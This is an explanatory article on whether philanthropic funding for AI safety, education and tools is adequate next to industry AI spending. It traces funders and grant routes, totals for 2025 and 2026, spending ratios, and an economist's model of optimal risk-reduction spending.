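# Has philanthropy spent enough on AI risk education and safety tools, compared with what the industry spends on AI?

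## What is being compared, and how donor money reaches AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. AI companies, governments and universities all pay for some of it, but since about 2015 most of the work outside the companies has depended on a small number of rich donors, who have paid for research, courses, journalism and software for testing AI models. Over the same period, the companies' spending on building and running AI has grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. People who work in the field disagree about whether the donors have given enough, partly because they measure "enough" against three different standards.

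The ratio standard compares what philanthropy spends on AI safety with what industry spends on AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, used an early version of it in July 2015, when FLI announced its first research grants. "So far all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent," he told an interviewer, as Malay Mail (2015) reported. Cari Tuna, who gives together with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, drew much the same contrast ten years later when she told Forbes India that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into making AI more capable. Such ratios are easy to calculate but also easy to misuse. The donors' side should include only philanthropic funding, which is money that individuals, foundations and donor funds give without expecting a financial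 return. It should exclude government grants and companies' own budgets. The industry's side could include capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, or research and development, or all costs, and the choice changes the answer a great deal. Much capex serves existing customers and doesn't develop new models. Even with the right figures on both sides, deciding what ratio would be fair requires a separate argument.

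Under the danger standard, the right sum depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how far spending can lower the odds, regardless of the industry's budget. To use invented numbers, if a billion dollars of safety work lowered the chance of a 100-trillion-dollar disaster by one in ten thousand, the expected saving would be ten billion dollars, and the billion would be well spent even though it would almost certainly make no difference. Open Philanthropy (2017), the organisation that advises Tuna and Moskovitz on their grants, reasoned this way when it said it was willing "to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". The difficulty is that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, and a person who puts it near zero will find almost any sum excessive.

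By the marginal standard, donors have given enough once marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar would do as distinct from the average dollar, falls very low. How soon it falls depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much more money the field can spend before its results per dollar drop sharply. In 2015 Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to FLI's grants. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 projects that FLI finally funded had been "below the bar" before that money came. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The sample is tiny, and Open Philanthropy thought FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants, but the results are some sign that more money could still do good in 2015.

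A year's giving can be enough by one of these standards and too little by another. For example, donors might spend a thousandth of what the industry spends and still run out of good projects to fund if too few people know how to do the work.

### Education, tools and the two senses of safety

Public education on AI risk means courses, videos, books, journalism and campaigns that inform people outside the field about AI's dangers. For example, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters who cover AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed from the start, recommended $807,000 of his money for the center in 2026. Safety tools are the software, datasets and test suites that people use to evaluate, inspect, monitor or secure AI systems. For example, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) builds tests of what AI models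 can do on their own. SFF recommended $775,000 for METR in the same round and listed a further $1,426,000 separately.

Both awards were for "general support", so the recipients can spend them on salaries, rent or whatever else their mission needs. Grantees like this freedom with good reason, but it makes it hard to calculate separate totals for education and tools from a list of grants. A researcher has to sort the grantees by their main activity, and many do several things.

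The word "safety" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and large-scale misuse. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The broad sense also includes work on present harms such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. Tallinn, who is usually concerned with the threat a superhuman intelligence would pose to human survival, has also funded work on present harms. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave Faculty AI, a London company, 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $434,000 and $316,000 at the time, for a programme on algorithmic bias, lack of transparency and data privacy.

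The totals depend on whether the broad or the narrow sense is used. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, contributed $10 million to launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which, according to Observer, backed research on bias, accountability and public-interest AI. Most or all of that money counts only in the broad sense, though the sum equals the gift from Elon Musk that began large-scale giving in the field. Donors also fund both kinds of work together. FLI's first grants, which Musk's money mostly paid for, went to work on aligning superintelligent systems and to a study of AI's effects on the economy.

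### From donor to grantee

Money from Tallinn that goes to AISafety Info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, first passes through SFF. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It organises the applications and their evaluation, and the donors decide where to give. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses others. A donor-advised fund is an account that lets donors take a tax deduction immediately and have the money sent to charities later.

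At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a panel reviews applications before any grants are made. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes a panel of six "recommenders" whom the funders choose by agreement, though the number has varied. Each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for each applicant, which estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do there. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the recommenders and the donor then use software to simulate many ways of delegating the budget, and they debate the results in a series of meetings. The donor makes the final decision. This process puts the marginal standard into practice. In 2025, when twelve recommenders handled a round worth an expected $34.92 million, SFF also published what they would have funded beyond Tallinn's money (SFF, *Further Funding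 Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). Other donors could use that list to choose grants.

The money finally passes through Ashgro, Inc., a charity that receives it on behalf of AISafety Info. Small projects often use this arrangement because a donor-advised fund pays charities, and a website with two or three staff may not be one. The sums can be modest; one of AISafety Info's two awards in the 2026 round was $30,000, from Tallinn and Moskovitz together.

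Money from Moskovitz and Tuna usually takes a shorter route. Their private foundation, Good Ventures, holds and pays out most of it, and some of the rest goes through donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches the options and recommends almost all the grants.

In regranting, a donor gives money to a trusted person or body that chooses the final recipients. SFF does this through "speculation grants", which exist because a full grant round takes months. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of SFF's description of the scheme, lists about 40 "speculators" with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. Each can make grants quickly from a personal allowance, which later changes depending on how well the grants turn out.

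The same dollar can be counted twice whenever it passes through an intermediary. In 2015 FLI gave £1 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy to two research institutes, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge (University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015)). Adding the donors' gifts to FLI's grants would count that £1 million twice. Donor-advised funds cause a different problem, because a gift to one looks like a completed donation even though the money may stay in the fund for years. The foundation of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori reported $126 million in grants in 2024, of which about $82 million went to Schwab Charitable, a donor-advised fund. Observer notes that the fund's public filings do not reveal where the couple's money ends up, so it is unclear whether any of it went to AI safety.

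### The main donors, 2015 to 2025

In January 2015 FLI published an open letter that called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Leading researchers from universities and companies signed it, including the founders of Google's DeepMind, and Musk responded with $10 million. According to Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Musk had "decided to donate" the money, while Musk himself said he was "committing" it. A pledge states an intention, a commitment binds money to a purpose, and only a payment transfers the money, but reports of giving often treat the three as the same.

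The Cambridge institute CSER (2015) announced that most of the $10 million was for technical research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. By July FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million over up to three years. This matches the roughly $6 million that GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* gives as the planned first wave of Musk's programme, plus the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added. FLI held back the remaining $4 million of the $10 million for whichever areas came to look most promising, as Kumar reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

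Open Philanthropy entered the field with that contribution. It grew out of a joint research project between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, took its name in 2014 and became independent in 2017. It concluded from the FLI grants that some academics would describe research they already planned to do as safety research. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, its largest grant in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

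In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, founded in 2015, and by Open Philanthropy's own account most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected the grant's benefits to come mostly from this partnership, more than from the research it funded. It argued that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

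The grant was about 25 times the size of the one to FLI, and it is hard to classify when comparing safety money with industry money. It was philanthropic and its purpose was safety, but it gave general support to an organisation that was building the technology. The total for the early years depends heavily on whether this grant is included.

Tallinn co-founded FLI and gave to the field for years before he had a regular system for it. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that was passing on Tallinn's donations. By 2026 the main round, which also drew on Moskovitz's money, had grown to an expected $63.64 million. Not all of this is for AI safety in either sense. The 2026 list includes a foundation for extending human lifespan, a project on animal communication and a conference on a branch of pure mathematics, so SFF's totals are only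 an upper limit on its AI safety giving.

The largest single gift of the period came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of shiba inu, a "meme coin" that had begun as a joke. In MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), Buterin says that he expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens and that it got roughly $500 million, half the figure in the headline. As a rough check, Intellispect's tax-return data list FLI's net assets at $537 million, though without a clear year. That total would be hard to explain without a gift of about the size Buterin describes.

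Buterin's 2021 gift of half a billion dollars to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is far larger than anything else in this history, but FLI did not spend it in one year. FLI's *Finances* page describes the gift as unconditional and in part an endowment. In 2024 FLI spent $17 million, 49% of it on grants to other organisations, and took in only $85,000 from individual and new donors. It covered the difference from the endowment. A chart that records the whole gift under 2021 therefore overstates how much money reached grantees, while one that counts only FLI's yearly spending leaves out a reserve that could last for decades at the 2024 rate.

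Another source of crypto money, the charitable fund of the exchange FTX, briefly promised more but collapsed with the exchange in November 2022. Moskovitz and Tuna remained the field's largest regular donors, and their adviser, Open Philanthropy, began to look for others. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, with the "co" reflecting its hope of serving several donors. Other billionaires, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, had committed more than $200 million to its initiatives that year, but the two funds they helped start deal with lead poisoning and economic growth.

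## How much donors and the industry have spent

Calculating a yearly total for AI safety philanthropy requires adding up grants from the funders' own lists. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all spending on AI safety in 2017 came to about $9 million. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours counted about $40 million from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went into reducing AI risk in 2020.

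In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese (2023) took the grant databases of the main funds, picked out the grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, and added them up by year, a method other people can repeat. He left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so his survey uses roughly the narrow sense of AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy. To avoid counting that money twice, he subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to LTFF before adding LTFF's own grants.

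McAleese's figures for 2023 are $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million in total. He thought his totals were probably too low because they mostly leave out small funds, individual donors, universities and the AI companies' own safety teams.

Some of his choices greatly affect the figures for particular years. He counted each grant in the year it was awarded, even if it covered several years, as with the $11 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 for five years. For 2022, he counted about $32 million from the FTX fund but excluded grants made after 1 August, because many of those recipients had to return the money in the bankruptcy. He also left Buterin's gift to FLI, which he valued at $665 million, off his chart, where it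 would have dwarfed every other sum.

### Donors in 2025 and 2026

Adding up the funding in the same way gives about $550 million for 2025 and, if the funders' plans hold, nearly $1.6 billion for 2026. The table shows the main funders' giving to AI safety in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 2025: 226 published grants from two funds. 2026: forecast |
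| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 2025: money it directed, "over" this sum. 2026: first half of the year, doubled |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 2025: estimate. 2026: planned maximum, perhaps for all its causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 55 | Estimated AI share of its recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | First grant round; overlaps with other rows |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2025: announced programme. 2026: estimate |
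| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | $30 million raised over three years, spread evenly |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 2026: first half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Planned grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | Guess; the fund has published no recent payout report |
| **Total** | **548** | **1,568** | |

Almost none of these figures are for money already paid. The 2025 column contains mostly awards and recommendations, which are commitments at best, and some of that money will reach grantees in later years. The 2026 column contains plans and projections. It excludes the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this field in 2025 and might add about $250 million in 2026.

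Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 total, so errors in its row matter most. Its figure may be too high because one of its two funds, the GCR Opportunities Fund, covers global catastrophic risks in general, and some of those grants may concern pandemics or other dangers. The figure could also be too low because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all its grants. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so unpublished AI safety grants could add at most $600 million to the $400 million in the table. The true addition is probably much smaller, because AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports.

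Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. It had moved a total of $89 million to AI risk work by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, an increase of $177 million in about six months. Doubling that gives roughly $350 million for the year, but large donors give unevenly, and a few big gifts in the spring could make this projection much too high.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended roughly $34 million in grants in 2025. Between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of that went to work on AI, depending on how one treats recipients that do several kinds of work. For 2026, SFF first planned to give $20 million to $40 million, but the main round grew to an expected $63.64 million. About $55 million of that would go to AI if AI's share stayed the same. Some of the money is Moskovitz's, and the table counts it twice if Coefficient Giving's forecast also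 includes it.

Two of the other funders focus only partly on AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, works on preventing misuse of AI and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, but also on AI welfare, meaning the interests that AI systems might have. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, spends some of its AI money on speeding up AI's capabilities, so only its safety programme belongs in the table.

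The small funds often pass on money from the large ones, so some of it may be counted twice. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, draws on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and LTFF. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund, a website where anyone can see the projects and the grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, has received money from Coefficient Giving. If all the money from Lightcone Commons, Manifund, BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and LTFF already appeared in other rows, the 2026 total would fall by only $43 million, or less than 3%. The overlap could be larger at Longview if any of the donors it advises also give through another funder in the table.

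The total also omits some funders, such as FLI, which would add about 3% to the 2025 figure if it spent at its 2024 rate. It leaves out donors who give directly to charities. A total that used the broad sense of AI safety would be larger still.

The 2026 figure is less certain than the 2025 one. The total would be about $1.1 billion if Coefficient Giving only doubles its 2025 giving, Longview moves no more money after June, and Macroscopic repeats its 2025 sum. It would be $1.8 billion if the OpenAI Foundation is included and every forecast proves correct. By the middle of 2026, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed only 46 grants for the year, compared with 184 for 2025, so most of the expected growth had not yet appeared in public records.

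Even the low figure would be twice the 2025 total. The 2025 total was almost seven times what McAleese found for 2023, though part of that rise comes from counting more funders and including whole funds, whereas he selected individual grants.

### Data centres and chips

For industry spending, most comparisons start with the capex of the four companies that spend the most on AI data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2025), in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, reported in early November 2025 that their forecasts for the year came to about $380 billion. Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion, Alphabet $91 billion to $93 billion and Meta $70 billion to $72 billion. Microsoft's forecast was for its financial year, which runs to June 2026, so the $380 billion mixes two periods. The total also leaves out much of what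 Microsoft spends on leases. A later count by the Financial Times put the four companies' capex for 2025 at about $410 billion.

The companies' spending plans for 2026 rose during the year. In April they totaled "as much as" $725 billion, the upper end of the companies' ranges, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. In July Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan from $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. By November the plans were about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). These add up to about $745 billion.

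The April figures imply that Microsoft then planned to spend about $190 billion. An accounting change that Microsoft mentioned in July may explain some or all of the drop to $175 billion. If so, the rise from $725 billion to $745 billion understates how much the companies' building plans grew. Bank of America forecasts that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, but these may not be the same four companies.

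Capex is a poor measure of what companies spend on making AI more powerful. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that most of its $220 billion would go to AI, which leaves an unknown part for everything else. Much of the AI spending is also for serving customers. Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of signed orders in April, Business Standard reported, and it needs buildings and chips to fill them. Meta has almost no cloud business. It says it benefits from AI mainly through better-targeted advertising, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. The $745 billion total includes data centres used to target advertisements as well as those used to train new models.

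### What a developer spends

The cost of developing AI would be a closer comparison for safety research. The leading independent developers published very little about their costs until autumn 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is preliminary and may change, but the company is legally responsible for the figures in it under securities law.

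Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Of this, $7.33 billion went on computing power and infrastructure, about three times as much as in 2024. The total also includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement, listed in Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). Without the settlement, costs would have been about $11.1 billion.

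Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Tom's Hardware subtracted the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training new models, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives $1.2 billion, so this spending rose about fivefold in a year.

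This figure is only an estimate of research spending. It leaves out researchers' salaries, which would raise it, but it is inflated by any ordinary office work included in Claude's internal use and by whatever computing power Anthropic's own safety researchers use.

Anthropic's costs kept rising after June. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The third quarter accounted for $9.86 billion of that, more than the first half of the year, partly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

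OpenAI has also filed for a share sale, but Tom's Hardware notes that the filing is confidential, so outsiders cannot yet see the same details about its costs.

Adding Anthropic's costs to the capex of the four large firms would inflate the industry's total, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Amazon builds a data centre and Anthropic pays to use it, the same chips appear in both Amazon's capex and Anthropic's costs. Double counting inflates the donors' total in the same way.

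### The ratios

These comparisons also often cite a figure from the State of AI Report 2025, an annual review of the field, which reportedly put yearly spending by US safety organisations outside the AI companies at about $133 million. This is far below the $550 million for 2025 because it covers only what those organisations spend in a year. The $550 million covers awards, some of them lasting several years, to recipients in any country, including universities.

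| Industry spending | Safety spending or giving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms' capex, 2025: $410 billion | US safety organisations' spending, 2025: $133 million | about 3,100 to 1 |
| Four firms' capex, 2025: $410 billion | Funders' awards, 2025: $548 million | about 750 to 1 |
| Four firms' planned capex, 2026: $745 billion | Funders' expected awards, 2026: $1,568 million | about 475 to 1 |
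| Anthropic's operating costs, 2025: $12.65 billion | Funders' awards, 2025: $548 million | about 23 to 1 |
| Anthropic's computing costs, 2025: $7.33 billion | Funders' awards, 2025: $548 million | about 13 to 1 |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026: $5.93 billion | Half of funders' expected awards, 2026: $784 million | about 8 to 1 |

The highest ratio in the table is roughly 400 times the lowest, and almost all of that spread comes from differences in what is counted. The claim that industry outspends safety philanthropy "by hundreds to one" is correct for industry's capex, but not necessarily for its research spending, for which the table has figures from only one company.

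The 8 to 1 ratio compares all the funders in the table with a single developer, so it is only a minimum for the industry. Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers also train models, and no public figure covers AI research spending across the industry.

The ratio of capex to giving is falling. If the four firms and the funders carry out their plans, the firms' capex will grow by about 80% between 2025 and 2026, while giving will nearly triple. Under the cautious assumptions, which put 2026 giving at $1.1 billion, the ratio would be about 660 to 1, still below the 2025 figure. The absolute gap is still widening, since capex is set to grow by $335 billion and giving by about $1 billion.

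All these ratios cover AI safety as a whole. A ratio for education and tools alone would be higher, because the funders also support alignment research, policy work and people changing careers. Calculating it would mean sorting hundreds of grants, since four of the funders in the table made more than 570 between them in 2025.

### The claim of 10,000 to 1

People who think donors have neglected AI safety often repeat that the world spends $10,000 on making AI more powerful for every dollar it spends on making it safe. One web page gives this ratio, supposedly based on spending of $100 billion on AI development and $250 million to $400 million on safety. Those figures give a ratio between 250 and 400 to 1, so the 10,000 to 1 claim is too high by a factor of 25 to 40.

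The claim is also wrong with better numbers. Capex of $410 billion would be 10,000 times the donors' total only if donors had given $41 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving alone awarded almost ten times that. Even the smallest of the donor-side figures for 2025, the $133 million for American safety organisations, gives a ratio of only about 3,100 to 1.

Mixing years can produce a ratio close to 10,000 to 1. Dividing the capex plans for 2026 by the $80 million that McAleese found for 2023 gives about 9,300 to 1. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million, the bottom of Ord's range for 2020, gives exactly 10,000 to 1. Either mistake would be easy to make, because people cite estimates of safety funding for years, while new capex figures come out every quarter. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether the claim began this way. The claim may have been close to the truth in 2020 for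 some definition of AI spending, but it is wrong for 2025 and 2026 under every pairing in the table.

### What the ratios leave out

AI companies and donors spend money on different things. Computing made up more than half of Anthropic's costs in 2025, and training a larger model takes more of it. The cost of safety work doesn't always rise in the same way. Once someone has built a good test for dangerous behaviour, other people can run it on many models at little extra cost, and a video about AI risk costs the same to make whether a thousand people watch it or a million. If companies doubled their capital spending next year, donors wouldn't necessarily have to double their giving to keep up.

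Some safety research gets more expensive as models grow, because it involves experiments on the models. McAleese calculated from tax returns that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for mathematical and conceptual work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. Two organisations are too few to prove anything about the field, but the difference is what one would expect if experiments need a lot of computing power.

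Each side of the ratios also combines money spent for different purposes. Companies spend part of their budgets on safety, and donors have sometimes paid for AI development, as with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Governments also pay for safety work that appears on neither side. The yearly totals leave out reserves such as FLI's endowment, which is about as large as all the 2025 giving in the table.

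Better disclosure would remove much of the guesswork. Coefficient Giving could publish a yearly total for the AI safety grants it keeps private, without naming the recipients. Funders could also report what they paid out each year as well as what they awarded, and identify the original source when they pass on another funder's gift. Manifund already makes everything public. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's public figure, by contrast, is for money raised, not money spent.

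The companies would have more to disclose. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource", according to its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The prospectus leaves the total of its future purchase commitments blank. Some of the contracts are hard to trace even through the suppliers. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found that a deal with the data-centre company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its regulatory filings. The most useful numbers for this comparison would be each company's yearly spending on developing new models, with safety research listed separately, and the share of capital spending that supports this work.

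Disclosure by the companies would change the answer more than disclosure by donors. If all $600 million of Coefficient Giving's unpublished or non-AI giving in 2025 had gone to AI safety, which is close to impossible, the capex ratio for that year would fall from about 750 to about 360. Replacing the four firms' capex with the industry's actual spending on model development could change the ratio much more.

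## The view that donors have given far too little

Coefficient Giving, which directs most of the field's money, also argues that the field has too little. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it dropped the name Open Philanthropy, it called efforts to reduce the risks of AI "profoundly underfunded". It also said that when outside donors ask it for advice, it can typically point them to grants it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

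### Why another donor's dollar might do more

A researcher's salary is the same whoever pays it, so a gap that wide needs explaining. It exists partly because Good Ventures turns down some projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. A new donor can start with those projects, while Good Ventures' next dollar goes to a weaker one, the best left that it is willing to fund.

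In policy work, the source of the money also affects what a group can achieve. Right-of-centre groups benefit from right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety research non-profit FAR.AI received commitments for 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

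When a grantee limits what it will take from Good Ventures, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, and it has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. The match is worth less than it looks, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. If a dollar at the grantee does 1.5 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the outside dollar does 1.5 units of good and moving Good Ventures' dollar to the grantee adds 0.5, for a total of 2. For the total to reach 5, the grantee would have to be three times as good as the marginal grant. If it were no better than the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

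So a multiple of two to five is possible if grantees much better than the marginal one are regularly short of a second funder. But Coefficient Giving gives no calculation for its range, and it is an interested party. It was already advising more than 20 donors on AI safety, and in the article it invites anyone who can give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. In its favour, it also directs readers to two independent advisers, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI was raising the returns to technical safety research, and says it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. These admissions make the argument for independent donors more believable, but they don't help anyone check the multiple.

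The multiple is also a better argument for more donors than for more money. It compares an outside dollar with Good Ventures' marginal dollar, and if that marginal dollar did very little good, five times as much could still be very little. A new donor who copied Good Ventures' grants would not have this advantage, and it should shrink as new donors fund the best neglected projects.

Coefficient Giving argues separately that the total is too small for the danger. It cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities.

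The total has grown greatly since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The $400 million cited earlier for 2025 probably covers more kinds of work. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It now says that staff time is its main constraint, but it still argues for spending quickly, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

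This growth increases the need for other donors in one respect. If Good Ventures triples its giving and grantees still want most of their money to come from elsewhere, other donors have to triple theirs too. They have begun to give more. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reported that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, though that figure covers all its causes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicts that "dozens" of other funders will also give money for AI in 2026.

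### An economist's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what it would be worth paying to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He treats that chance much as economists treat the chance of dying in a car crash or a pandemic. His model has three main parts.

The first is the probability of the catastrophe, which Jones sets at 1% over the next ten years in his baseline. This is low compared with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

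The second is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, scaled up to one death. American government agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Jones counts only people who are alive today, so the argument doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about future generations.

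The third part is how much spending lowers the risk. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, with each dollar reducing the risk less than the one before.

In its simplest form, the model says that the best level of spending satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. With a low guess of 0.01 for η and a δ of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

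The full model gives much larger answers. The table shows the best yearly spending when one assumption changes and the others stay at the baseline.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
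| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about a third. Gilson (2026) noted in a Stanford article on the research that 1% of U.S. GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

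### Which assumption matters most

An approximation that Jones provides makes it possible to follow one case by hand:

best share ≈ W − 1 / (ξ × T)

W is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all the removable risk. ξ is the fraction of that risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives.

A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left to live, and will have 30 left when the danger from AI arrives in ten years. Adjusted for this and for discounting, the remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. If the risk is 0.5% and half of it can be removed, W is 120 × 0.25%, or 0.3. With ξ at one half and T at ten, the second term is 1/5, or 0.2. The best share is therefore about 0.1, or 10% of GDP a year, close to the exact answer of 8.3%.

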